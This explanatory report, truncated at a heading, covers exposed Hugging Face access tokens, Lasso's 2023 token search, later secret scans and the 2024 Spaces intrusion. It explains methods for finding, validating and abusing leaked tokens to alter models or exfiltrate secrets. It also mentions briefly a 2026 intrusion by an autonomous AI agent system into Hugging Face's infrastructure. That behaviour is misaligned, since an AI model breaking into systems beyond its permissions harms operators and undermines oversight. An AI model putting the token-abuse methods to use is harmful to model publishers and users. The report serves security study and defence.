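# Leaked Hugging Face Access Tokens and the 2024 Spaces Secrets Intrusion

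## What a Hugging Face access token allows

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website with the largest public collection of AI models and datasets. An access token is a secret string of characters, beginning with hf_, that lets a program act on the Hub as a particular user, much as a password does for a person. In November 2023 the security firm Lasso searched public code for tokens, and Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, counted 1,681 that still worked. Some of them could be used to change the repositories of Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, which publish widely used language models. In May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for hosting apps, and might have reached credentials that users stored there. A leaked token can also affect people who only download models, even though they need no token for most of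 them. A program that loads a model by name normally fetches the current files from the publisher's repository, and anyone who has a publisher's token with write access can replace those files.

### Repositories and organizations

Hugging Face says the Hub holds more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million apps. Each is stored in a repository, a folder whose changes Git tracks. Git is the version-control system most programmers use for source code. A model repository contains the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), configuration files and usually a written description. A dataset repository contains data, and an app's repository contains its code.

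To change a repository, a user bundles the new or edited files into a commit and pushes it to the Hub, which keeps a history where visitors can see what each commit changed. The guide *Getting Started with Repositories* also describes pull requests, which let a user propose a change for review before it enters the main branch, the version most people download. A user with write access can ordinarily skip this review and commit directly to the main branch, and so can someone who has stolen that user's token. The Hub's storage buckets, which are meant for large working files, keep no version history.

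Companies, universities and research groups usually publish through an organization, a shared account with its own members and repositories. Its admins give each member one of five roles, which Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* defines as follows.

| Role | What the member can do |
|---|---|
| no_access | Nothing in the organization's repositories, unless an admin grants access to particular ones |
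| read | Read the repositories and the organization's settings |
| contributor | Also create repositories, and change only those the member created |
| write | Create, rename, delete or edit any of the organization's repositories |
| admin | Also manage members and the organization's profile |

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) objects that the write role violates least privilege, the security principle that each person should hold only the permissions the job requires. For example, an engineer with the write role who maintains one small model can overwrite the organization's most popular one. On the paid Team and Enterprise plans, admins can sort repositories into groups and give members a separate role in each, as *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains. The objection still applies to organizations without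 such a plan, where an admin who wants something narrower than write can offer only the contributor role.

An organization's name also influences what people download. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, a small sample, and most of those who reuse models said they commonly choose ones from leading technology companies or treat a high download count as a sign that others trust the model. This habit helps an intruder because a file pushed with a token belonging to a member of a well-known organization appears under that organization's name.

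### Types of token

Programs use an access token instead of a password to download private models, upload files through Git, or send requests to models running on other companies' servers. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three types of token.

Hugging Face's classic access tokens are of two types, read and write. A read token can read every repository its owner can read, including private ones that belong to the owner or the owner's organizations. A write token can also change every repository the owner can change. Neither type is limited to particular repositories, so a classic token made to download one private model can also read every other repository the owner can read.

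The owner of a fine-grained token chooses its permissions and the repositories or organizations they apply to. Hugging Face made this type the default in 2024 and said it would retire classic tokens "as soon as fine-grained access tokens reach feature parity", according to Kovacs in *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. According to its documentation, Hugging Face still offered both classic types in 2026, so a leaked token may be one of them. A fine-grained token may also grant broad access, since the presets that Hugging Face introduced in *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) include one named Full Access.

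Until 2024, Hugging Face also had organization tokens, which belonged to an organization rather than a person. Hugging Face had already declared them obsolete when Lasso made its search, and its Python library refused to log in with them. Lasso's researchers edited the library's login function to skip that check. The tokens could no longer write but could still read, and the researchers used an exposed one to download a private Microsoft model. Evidently the check ran in the software on the user's machine, while the Hub still accepted the tokens for reading. Hugging Face fixed this after Lanyado reported it.

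In May 2024 Hugging Face removed organization tokens, saying that this improved "traceability and audit capabilities". When a whole organization shares a token, an investigator can't tell which member used it for an unusual download. Automated jobs still need an identity that remains when an employee leaves, and in June 2026 Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced service accounts as a replacement. These accounts belong to an organization on the Enterprise plan and can use only fine-grained tokens.

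### How far a token reaches

A token can perform an action on a repository only if the token's permission and its owner's role both allow it. For example, a member with the read role in an organization cannot change anything there, even with a write token, and an admin cannot make changes with a read token. *Tokens Management* describes how organizations on paid plans can restrict access further, for instance by refusing classic tokens.

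A hypothetical user owns 5 repositories, has the write role in an organization with 40, and has the read role in another with 25. Neither organization uses resource groups or restricts tokens. The user's classic write token can change 45 repositories (5 + 40) and read all 70. A classic read token can read the same 70 but change none. A fine-grained token with write permission on one model in the first organization can change only that model. A fine-grained token with write permission on a model in the second organization could not change it, because the user has only the read role there.

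Judging the risk of a leaked token requires knowing how many repositories it can read, how many it can change, and how many of each are public. Suppose a token can read 70 repositories, 60 of them public, and can change 45. A thief who wants to copy files gains access only to the 10 private repositories, since anyone can already read the rest. A thief who wants to alter files can do so in all 45, and the public ones are the more valuable targets because strangers download them.

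Both numbers can change without any change to the token itself. If an admin in the second organization promotes the user from read to write, the same classic write token can change all 70 repositories. If the admin promotes the user only to contributor, and the user then creates 3 repositories there, the token can change 48 of the 73 repositories. A token that was nearly harmless when someone pasted it into a script can therefore become dangerous years later because the user's job changed.

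The count of 45 also covers only existing repositories. The write role allows a token's holder to create new ones under the organization's name. Lasso's researchers demonstrated their access by creating an empty model repository named "test" in meta-llama, the organization through which Meta publishes its Llama models.

Anyone who finds a token can learn what it allows by sending the Hub a "whoami" request, which returns the owner's name, the token's permissions, and the owner's organizations and role in each. Lasso used this request to check which tokens were live and then to map what each could reach. A thief could do the same within seconds of finding a token.

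### Spaces and their secrets

A Space is an app that Hugging Face hosts, usually a model demo that visitors can try in a browser. A Space secret is a credential that the owner enters in the Space's settings to keep it out of the code. When the app runs, it normally receives the secret as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program.

The secret may be a database password, a key for an outside service, or a Hugging Face access token. The company's guide to its Python library gives the example of an app that uses a stored token to upload the images it generates to a dataset. A token stored this way keeps all its permissions. If the invented user puts a classic write token into the settings of a weekend project, whoever obtains it can change 45 repositories, including 40 that belong to an employer who may not know the project exists.

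A leaked token with write access to a Space can also expose the Space's secrets. According to *Spaces Overview*, the app rebuilds and restarts each time someone pushes a commit to its repository. The new code then runs with the secrets in its environment, so anyone who can change the code can add a line that copies them elsewhere. Those secrets may include credentials for services unrelated to Hugging Face.

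### Exposure, unauthorized access and tampering

News reports on both events use "leak", "hack", "breach" and "theft" almost interchangeably, so this report uses three terms with fixed meanings. Exposure means someone who should not have a credential could read it. Unauthorized access means someone used a credential or a flaw to enter a system without permission. Tampering means someone changed a model, dataset or app without permission.

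Exposure, unauthorized access and tampering require different evidence. A token in a public file proves exposure, even if nobody noticed it. Proof of unauthorized access normally comes from login and request records, because downloading a private model adds nothing to the repository's history. Tampering tends to add a commit that no maintainer recognizes, although Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker could also rewrite the history to hide it.

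In 2023, Lasso found tokens exposed on a large scale, and its researchers tested them and used some to gain access. Lanyado wrote that the firm had the capability to manipulate existing models, but he described no model that anyone had manipulated, and the empty test repository changed no existing file. Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* uses "could" in its headline but then states that "The leak gave hackers access to hundreds of corporate accounts". Lasso's report shows only its own researchers using the tokens. Others may have found the same tokens earlier, but a search of public code cannot show whether they did.

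In 2024, Hugging Face said that it had detected unauthorized access to Spaces and that "a subset of Spaces' secrets" might have been exposed. The passages that Kovacs quotes mention no altered model, dataset or app. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reported the possible exposure as fact, and SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* did much the same. Vumetric's *AI platform Hugging Face says hackers stole auth tokens from Spaces* (2024) went further by attributing to the company a claim of theft, which is stronger than the company's words as quoted beneath the headline. The suspicion was still reasonable, and users with secrets in Spaces were right to replace them without waiting for proof, but the headlines don't establish whether anyone took or used a token.

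Hugging Face distinguished unauthorized access from tampering more clearly two years later, after a separate intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its internal infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. It separately reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. Checking files and finding them intact is a stronger result than finding no evidence of a change, and the company reported only the weaker result for its millions of public repositories.

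## The 2023 search that found 1,681 working tokens

Lasso is a start-up that specializes in security for language models and other generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*. Lanyado, one of its researchers, published the results of its search on December 4, 2023. His post advises companies to adopt "a security solution" for inspecting code and ends with a button for booking a demo, so Lasso stood to gain customers if the results alarmed readers. But Hugging Face confirmed the central finding when it announced that all the tokens Lasso had found were no longer valid. The breakdown of what those tokens could access comes from Lasso's own account.

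The researchers wanted to know whether exposed tokens could lead to three of the risks listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that gives guidance on software security. The three risks were attacks through a supplier's models or data, poisoning of training data, and theft of models.

### How the researchers found and tested the tokens

Lasso used the ordinary search functions of the Hub and GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public source code. Hugging Face tokens share a recognizable format, so Lasso could search for that format without knowing any particular token. GitHub's search accepted a description of the format but displayed only the first 100 results, so one search with about 2,400 matches left roughly 96% of them hidden.

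The researchers got past the cap by splitting the broad search into many narrow ones. Each search covered only tokens that began with a particular combination of characters, so it had few enough results to display in full.

The Hub's search accepted only a fragment of text, not a description of a format, and it returned strings that resembled the fragment. Lanyado's team adjusted its searches and scanned again. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* adds that the researchers collected the tokens from these results by hand.

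Lanyado writes that the team found all of the tokens on both sites, but he doesn't explain how it knew. Lasso's count is best read as a minimum, because a search function finds only what the site has indexed, and people also leave credentials in places that a search of source code doesn't cover. For example, PyPI (2024), the main public library of Python software, disclosed that one of its administrators had leaked a GitHub token inside a compiled file, which is machine-readable code. The file was part of a packaged program on a third site, Docker Hub.

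The researchers tested each string with the Hub's "whoami" request to see whether it was a working token, because a string in the right format may be a made-up example or a token its owner has already revoked. For a working token, the reply included the owner's email address, which Lasso later used to send a warning. *Meta AI Models' Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach*, an unsigned rewrite of a news report, says that the researchers found 1,976 tokens before this test. If that is right, 85% of them worked.

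The researchers then listed the models and datasets each owner could reach, both public and private.

### What the tokens could reach

Lanyado reports the following totals.

| What Lasso counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Working tokens | 1,681 |
| Organizations whose accounts the tokens could access | 723 |
| Tokens with write permission | 655 |
| Tokens with write permission that extended to an organization | 77 |
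| Heavily downloaded datasets the researchers could change | 14 |
| Private models the researchers could download | More than 10,000 |

News reports disagree about the figures 655 and 77, largely because Lanyado's wording is loose. He writes that among the 723 organizations' accounts, "655 users' tokens" had write permission, "77 of them to various organizations". TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported this as 655 organizations' tokens. BankInfoSecurity's *API Flaws Put AI Models at Risk of Data Poisoning* (2023) reported that the vast majority of the 723 accounts had write permission, evidently because 655 is 91% of 723. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions access to "over 600 accounts" belonging to organizations such as Google and Meta.

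The figures make most sense as counts of tokens, since a write token can change an organization's files only where its owner's role allows it. On this reading, 655 of the 1,681 tokens (39%) allowed changes to at least their owners' personal repositories. Of these, 77, fewer than 5% of all the tokens, belonged to people who could also write to an organization's repositories. The other 578 allowed changes only to personal repositories. CloudTweaks (2023), which republished an article from the technology site VentureBeat, comes close to this reading. It attributes the 655 tokens to users and describes the 77 as giving full control over the repositories of several prominent companies.

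The 77 tokens do not necessarily correspond to 77 organizations, since one engineer may belong to several organizations and several engineers may belong to the same one. Lanyado does not state how many organizations the researchers could have altered, but the number is lower than 723, which includes organizations where a token gave only read access. (*Meta AI Models' Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach* gives 722.) The tokens did not give access to anyone's GitHub repositories, although TechTarget's article states that they did. People had left some of the tokens on GitHub, but a Hugging Face token works only on Hugging Face.

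The same unsigned article places 1,326 of the tokens on GitHub and 370 on the Hub. These add up to 1,696, which is 15 more than the number of working tokens and 280 fewer than the number found. The breakdown may cover only working tokens and count 15 of them twice because they appeared on both sites, but Lanyado gives no figures by site to check this against. About four in five of the tokens in the breakdown were on GitHub, where Hugging Face could not remove them itself.

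The dataset and private-model figures also changed in retelling. Lanyado wrote that the 14 datasets had "tens and hundreds of thousands of downloads a month". BankInfoSecurity reported hundreds of thousands of users a month, but one user's program may download the same dataset many times. Lanyado also wrote that the private models were "associated with" more than 2,500 datasets. He did not say that those datasets were private, so they cannot be counted as private material that a thief could have taken.

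### What Lasso demonstrated and what it inferred

Lanyado's post describes two actions that went beyond checking and mapping permissions. In the first, the researchers created an empty "test" repository in meta-llama, which they confirmed by searching the Hub before and after.

The test proved that a stranger could publish something new under Meta's name, but not that they could alter Llama 2, the language model Meta had released that year. Even members with the contributor role can create repositories. The claim about Llama 2 depends on the permissions the researchers had mapped, which Lanyado describes as full read and write access to Meta's Llama 2, BigScience and EleutherAI.

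Those permissions are good evidence, because the Hub checks them before accepting a change. The researchers inferred that they could alter Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's BLOOM, but did not try. The permissions also do not show how long an altered file would have stayed in place before a maintainer noticed it. Lasso did not test how such a change would affect a model or the people who download it.

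The tokens gave varying levels of access to the best-known companies' accounts. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that a Google token had contributor privileges, which would let an attacker steal Google's data or publish a malicious new model under its name. *Meta AI Models’ Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach* reports that only one token could write to Meta's Llama repositories, two could write to Pythia and BLOOM, and the Microsoft and VMware tokens could only read. The article should be treated with some caution because it wrongly describes Pythia and BLOOM as Meta's models. If its count is right, the danger to Llama 2 came from a single token, which nobody could use again once it was revoked.

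The second action was the download of a private Microsoft model, the only private model Lanyado reports downloading. The figure of more than 10,000 refers to models the researchers could have copied, and he puts "steal" in quotation marks when he gives it. CloudTweaks likewise writes that they "had the opportunity" to take the models.

### Why deprecated organization tokens could still read

The Microsoft download exposed a flaw in how Hugging Face had deprecated, or declared obsolete, its organization tokens. Safety, a company that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities, keeps a copy of the Python library's change history, which lists the block on logging in with these tokens under version 0.5.0, released in 2022. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* places the deprecation and the block during Lasso's investigation in late 2023, but the change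 history shows the block was already in place.

The flaw came from how login works in this library. Hugging Face's *Login and logout* explains that the function saves a token on the user's machine so that later commands can send it to the Hub. When someone supplied an organization token, the function returned an error and did not save it, but the token stayed valid on the Hub's servers, which control who may download a private file.

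Lasso's researchers removed the check from their copy of the library, but their attempts to write still failed. This implies that the servers had stopped accepting organization tokens for changes while continuing to accept them for downloads.

Partly retiring organization tokens may have been more dangerous than not retiring them at all. A company that knew its tokens were deprecated had reason to think that old copies in public code were harmless. An employee who tested one through the official library would get an error and could easily conclude that the token no longer worked. Anyone retiring a type of credential should therefore test it with a request sent directly to the server rather than through the official library.

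Hugging Face's fix removed these tokens' read access. Part of the old system presumably remained, since SecurityWeek reported the tokens' complete removal only after the 2024 Spaces intrusion.

### How the owners and Hugging Face responded

Lasso wrote to all the users and organizations it had identified, asking them to respond and recommending that they revoke the exposed tokens and delete them from their repositories. Lanyado says many did so the day they received the report, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware. Press accounts of these revocations also cite Lasso.

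Same-day revocation shows that the companies reacted quickly once they knew, but not how long the tokens had already been public. Lanyado gives no dates for when people first posted them. In PyPI's case, the administrator's token first became public in March 2023, more than a year before the security company JFrog reported it in June 2024. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that even companies with high levels of security had not known their tokens were public.

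Hugging Face told TechTarget that the exposure was "due to users posting their tokens" on the Hub, GitHub and other platforms, and it advised users not to publish tokens on any code-hosting site. It also said it was giving companies on its enterprise plan finer control over token permissions, improving its detection of malicious behavior, and working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

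Lanyado placed more of the responsibility on Hugging Face. He wrote that it and similar platforms "aren't taking active actions" to protect users whose tokens are exposed, and recommended that Hugging Face constantly scan for exposed tokens and either revoke them or notify their owners. He pointed out that GitHub already revoked its own tokens when someone pushed them to a public repository.

Hugging Face's explanation is accurate in that users did post the tokens. But people who write code will always make this mistake occasionally, and the company that issues a credential is in the best position to limit the damage. It knows the format, can check whether a token works without impersonating anyone, and can contact the owner directly. Hugging Face needed GitHub's cooperation to catch tokens posted on GitHub, but it could have caught those on the Hub, perhaps 370 of them, without outside help,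 because they were in files on its own site that an outsider could find with the site's search function.

### Whether researchers should test credentials they find

Lasso used the tokens without their owners' permission, which was unauthorized access even if the firm meant well. The "whoami" request is the easiest use to justify. It kept Lasso from sending warnings about nearly 300 dead tokens, if the reported total of 1,976 is right, and people who get false alarms may ignore the next warning. It also identified the token's owner, who is the person to warn but not always the person who posted the token. A contractor might paste a client's token into a public script that shows only the contractor's name. The request changes nothing on the Hub, and anyone else who found the token could have sent it.

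A finder who knows what a token can access can also warn other people which models to avoid when the owner does not answer. In 2025 the security company Tenable (2025) found a privileged Hugging Face token in the code of a public project. It asked the maintainers for a security contact in April and again in early May, and later cited a lack of responses. Tenable then published an advisory naming three organizations on the Hub that someone could compromise with the token, and telling readers to treat all of those organizations' models as untrusted.

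There are objections even to this limited testing. The reply to a "whoami" request contains personal information, and Lasso collected it for the owners of 1,681 tokens. Listing an organization's private repositories is more intrusive, because the names alone may reveal an unreleased product or a confidential customer. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, examined an exposed key belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI and established how many private models the key could reach. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that some of them appeared to have been made for work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. Such details help in judging how serious a leak is, but xAI had not chosen to share them.

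The owner of a leaked token can usually work out what it gives access to without help from the person who found it. PyPI's account of its own leak lists the organizations that the administrator's token could control and reports no signs of malicious activity. The owner can also judge much better than any outsider whether someone misused the token, since only the owner and the platform can see the relevant records. Testing by outsiders can make those records harder to interpret, because the researchers' requests appear in the logs alongside any that a thief made. A company reviewing its logs will then need the researchers to say exactly what they did and when.

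Creating the "test" repository is harder to defend than checking the token's permissions. Those permissions already showed Lasso that it could write to meta-llama, and the demonstration proved less than they suggested. It mainly produced striking screenshots for a company with products to sell. An empty repository harms nobody, though, and a screenshot may persuade an executive who would ignore a table of permissions. But Lasso could have sent Meta the permissions privately and asked it to confirm them. Lanyado does not say whether the researchers later deleted the repository.

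The Microsoft download showed that the Hub still accepted organization tokens, even though the official library refused them. The researchers couldn't have learned this from the permissions, only by trying to use a token. That gave them a good reason to run the experiment, though not necessarily on Microsoft's private model. If a willing company had given them an organization token, they would have found the same flaw without copying a stranger's confidential work. Lanyado doesn't say whether they looked for such a company, or what they did with the copy.

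A reasonable rule for someone who finds a token is to make the least intrusive request that identifies the owner, then stop and report the token. Further requests are justified only if they would answer an important question that neither the owner nor a test account could answer. Even then, the finder should keep a record of every request and get legal advice beforehand, because good intentions may not count as permission under computer-misuse laws.

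Finders can now avoid most of this. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, anyone who finds another person's token can submit it to the company for immediate revocation, without having any rights over the account. The finder doesn't need to learn whose token it is or what it opens. Revocation can interrupt a service that depends on the token, but the owner of a token in public code would have to replace it anyway.

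## Exposed tokens found since 2023

In 2026 researchers were still finding working Hugging Face tokens in public, including some with write access to whole organizations' repositories. Whether there were fewer than in 2023 is unknown, because no later study repeated Lasso's search. The later studies covered other places, mainly datasets, hosted apps and GitHub commits, and their definitions of a leak differed.

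### Tokens in public datasets

The widest search of the Hub since Lasso's covered its public datasets, which people download to train models. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports that his company, Truffle Security, checked 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Most were for other services, such as Google's cloud, databases and email senders. Only 787, about 0.4%, were Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write permission and 70 had admin rights in an organization. Truffle Security sells software for finding leaked credentials, so like Lasso it benefits from alarming results, but it did check that each credential worked.

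The 787 tokens are a minimum because the scan did not finish cleanly on every public dataset, although the post says that it covered them all. It took in about 815,000 dataset repositories and finished cleanly on about 670,000 of them, or 82%. Hugging Face's *Datasets*, an undated listing on the Hub, shows 1,130,423 public datasets, and the clean scans cover only 59% of that number.

Scaling the result up to the missing datasets would be a mistake, though. According to it4sec's *Hugging Face security analysis*, Ayrey had found around 70,000 live credentials after scanning about a quarter of Hugging Face. Multiplying by four would have predicted 280,000, well above the eventual total. One likely reason is that the same credentials recur, so a scan finds fewer new ones as it goes on.

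The same credentials recur because people build datasets out of other datasets. A program that collects training data copies public code and web pages along with any credentials in them, and other people then filter or repackage the collection and publish it again. Ayrey reports that 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in ten or more. In the most extreme case, someone pasted a key for the blockchain service Infura into a ChatGPT conversation that was later included in WildChat, a published collection of chats. From there, the key was copied into 1,131 datasets.

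Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 came from material that dataset publishers had scraped from elsewhere, and owners had leaked only 63 in their own repositories. Owners of scraped tokens are harder to warn because Hugging Face emails the publisher when its scanner finds a working credential in a public upload, and the publisher of a scraped dataset usually doesn't know the token's owner. The owner also can't delete the copies, and has to revoke the token to make the copies harmless.

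The 63 tokens that owners leaked themselves may be the more dangerous, since they can be stored beside the files they give access to. For example, the head of product at an AI infrastructure start-up left a write token in the company's own benchmark dataset. An administrator of several organizations that publish training data exposed a write token in one of those organizations' datasets. Anyone who opened those files could have found the token and an obvious target for it.

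Ayrey's post is dated June 1, 2026, but Truffle Security most likely published it in late July or August. The post mentions "the OpenAI and Hugging Face news", evidently the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's part in it on July 21. *The Dig*, the index of Truffle Security's blog, lists the post between the July and August release notes. The date matters because the scan began before the news broke, and Hugging Face's July disclosure advised users to replace their access tokens. Some of the 787 tokens may therefore have stopped working since.

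### Tokens in Spaces

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied apps instead of datasets. Between September 2024 and December 2025 they collected 972,546 public apps, of which 938,602 were Spaces. The rest came from Replicate and ModelScope, two other platforms that host AI apps. They found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 apps, including 125 Hugging Face keys. Their scanner identified credentials by format, and the paper describes no test of whether they still worked. The count of 125 covers all three platforms, not just Spaces.

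Most of the leaks were in source code, where a developer had typed a credential into a file instead of storing it as a Space secret. The researchers found 2,934 different hard-coded tokens in 3,209 Spaces, or about one Space in 300. One user had put the same OpenAI key in three Spaces.

The second route was the container image, which packages an app with all the software it needs to run. Anyone could download the images of 713,613 Spaces, and the researchers found 357 different tokens in them. An image can include scripts and configuration files that are not in the app's repository, so an owner who checks only the repository may miss a leak.

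Leaks also spread between images, because developers often build a new image on top of an existing one. An official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's official account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps, whose developers had presumably never seen it. This case counts as 77 leaks by number of affected apps but only one by number of distinct tokens.

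The third route was the run-time log, the record of what an app prints while it runs. Hugging Face showed the button for opening a log only to a Space's developers, but its servers would issue any user a temporary pass that opened the log of any public Space. As with the organization tokens in 2023, Hugging Face had restricted access in the user interface but not on the server.

A developer could therefore follow the official advice to store a credential as a Space secret and still expose it with a line of debugging code that printed it. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that traced secrets through each app's code to see whether they reached a printing command, and it flagged 936 apps. They checked a random sample of 500 by hand and confirmed a leak in 94 (18.8%), a rate that would mean about 176 leaking apps among the 936. Many of the wrongly flagged apps printed only the first few characters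 of a key, or printed the key only when a request failed.

The program could also miss leaks. To estimate how many, the researchers examined 100 high-risk apps that it had not flagged and found two that wrote secrets to their logs. They regard this as a low rate and expect it to be lower still among ordinary apps. But 30,876 apps used stored secrets and wrote to logs, and 2% of those would be about 600, more than three times the estimated 176. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that most of the log leaks may be in apps that the program did not flag.

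Hugging Face masked its own tokens in the logs by hiding strings that begin with hf_, so the logs mainly exposed keys for other companies' services, such as OpenAI and Amazon's cloud. Some of those keys belonged to visitors, because 138 apps logged credentials that visitors had typed in.

Dev Mode, which lets developers edit a running Space remotely, also left a gap in the masking. Web servers often record the temporary pass that opens it, and the researchers found 15 public Spaces in Dev Mode whose logs contained such a pass. Someone who used it could take control of the app and read its secrets, including a Hugging Face token that the log had hidden.

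Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws that Gu and colleagues reported and paid them $2,369 in rewards, but it had not closed public access to logs when they wrote the paper. Their 643 emails to app owners therefore did not mention that access, so an owner could learn that an app printed a key but not that strangers could read it. Until Hugging Face confirms a fix, developers should assume that anything a public Space prints is public and replace any credential that one has already printed.

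### Leaks through Gradio and the Python library

Two flaws disclosed in 2026 could expose a token that its owner had never put in a public file.

The first was in Gradio, a Python package that many developers use to build web pages for demos. A Gradio app can include a button for signing in with a Hugging Face account. The real sign-in works only inside Spaces, so elsewhere Gradio imitated it. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) explains that when a visitor opened the imitation sign-in page, the server put its own saved Hugging Face token in the visitor's session cookie, a small piece of data stored by the browser. The visitor could then decode the cookie and use the token.

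The flaw affected versions from 4.16.0 up to, but not including, 6.6.0, according to *CVE-2026-27167 Detail*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Tenable reported the flaw on February 11, 2026, and a week later the vendor replied that version 6.6.0 fixed it.

Tenable rates the flaw High, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) gives it 5.9 out of 10, or Medium. The lower score reflects a difficult attack, which is reasonable because the app has to run outside Spaces, include the sign-in feature and be reachable over a network, and the server has to have a saved token. But the score includes only harm to the secrecy of data, not to its integrity. That fits a read token, but a write token could also let an attacker change data, so the danger to a particular server depends mostly on which kind is saved there.

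Users must install a fixed version of Gradio to be protected, and they are often slow to do so. Gu and colleagues found 139,475 apps, 14% of those they studied, running Gradio versions with other, older known flaws that may let outsiders run commands on the server. Running an outdated version does not prove that an attack would succeed.

The second flaw was in huggingface_hub, the official Python library. Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* reports that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 often saved a user's token in a file that every account on the same computer could read. This hardly matters on a personal laptop, but on a shared university server, another user who could open the owner's home directory could copy the token and act as the owner on the Hub.

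Version 1.16.0 makes the file private, but it corrects an existing file only when the library next saves a token, so someone who upgrades and never logs in again may keep the old, readable file. On a shared machine, another user may already have copied the token, so it is safer to create a new one, log in with it after upgrading, and revoke the old one.

### Counts across GitHub

Most of the tokens Lasso found were apparently on GitHub. The most comparable later figure is from GitGuardian, which reports that Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

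The number of leaked Hugging Face keys stayed flat in 2025 while the number of developers active on public GitHub grew by 33%, so leaks per developer fell by about a quarter. Leaks of credentials for AI services in general rose by 81% that year. The fall in Hugging Face leaks per developer may be modest progress, but it does not prove that developers became more careful, because many of the new ones may have used commercial models such as OpenAI's and never had a Hugging Face token to leak.

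*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents handle credentials, calls GitGuardian's annual total "a vendor measurement, not a census". The paper notes that the total depends on which formats the company's software recognizes and how it treats duplicates, and that detection does not establish that a credential worked.

GitGuardian's totals have changed between editions. That paper quotes a 2024 total of 23.8 million leaked credentials of all kinds, whereas SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), reporting on the next edition, gives about 21 million for that year. The 28.6 million leaks of 2025 are a 34% rise from the lower figure and a 21% rise from the higher one. A revision of that size could easily turn a flat count for Hugging Face keys into a small rise or fall.

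Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers credentials of all kinds. The company searched an August 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories, tested the credentials it found, and reported that 543,699 still worked in July 2026. It argues that the problem is growing, because files last changed in 2014 contained 3.7 working credentials per million files, compared with 11.6 for files from 2025.

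That comparison is weaker than it looks because owners of credentials from 2014 had twelve years to revoke them before the test, while owners of credentials from 2025 had less than two. Even if people had leaked credentials at the same rate every year, the recent files would contain more working ones.

The scan is better evidence of how long leaks last. Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, in a fixed group of credentials that had worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% a year later. Neither result is specific to Hugging Face, but both suggest that owners who do not act soon after a leak often never do.

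### Why the counts do not form a trend

The four counts of Hugging Face tokens differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Study | Where it looked | What it counted | Out of how many | Hugging Face tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 2023 | Code on GitHub and the Hub, through the sites' search functions | Tokens that the Hub accepted | Unknown | 1,681 |
| GitGuardian, 2025 | A year of public GitHub commits | Detected leaks, whether or not the key worked | Not comparable | Over 130,000 |
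| Gu and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Code and container images of apps on three platforms | Different strings that a scanner recognized | 972,546 apps | 125 |
| Ayrey, 2026 | Public datasets on the Hub | Different tokens that still worked | About 815,000 datasets, 670,000 of them scanned cleanly | 787 |

Lasso's 1,681, Ayrey's 787 and GitGuardian's 130,000 don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk. Lasso and Truffle Security counted the working tokens that were public at one time, including old ones, while GitGuardian counted leaks over a year, including keys that had already stopped working. A token that someone leaked in January and revoked the next day would add to GitGuardian's count but would be missing from a scan in July.

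The shares of tokens with write permission are also hard to compare. Of Lasso's tokens, 39% had write permission, against 30% of those in the datasets. This might mean that more people were choosing limited tokens by 2026, or equally that training data contains more tokens from scripts that only download models, which don't need write permission. None of the four counts would include a token stolen through the Gradio flaw or copied from a shared computer, because such a token need not appear in a public file.

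The tokens Lasso found in 2023 no longer work, so none of the 787 working tokens in the datasets can be among them. Each is a token that Lasso's search missed or that someone exposed later.

Measuring a trend would require running the same search at regular intervals and testing every token the same way. Hugging Face could do this for its own site by publishing how many of its tokens the site's scanner finds each year and how many still work a month later.

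## The 2024 intrusion into Spaces secrets

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face announced that someone had gained unauthorized access to Spaces, and that it suspected the intruder had read some of the secrets stored there. Lasso had found its tokens in public code, but these secrets belonged to people who had followed Hugging Face's advice to keep credentials out of their code and enter them in the settings of a Space.

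### How a Space secret reaches the app

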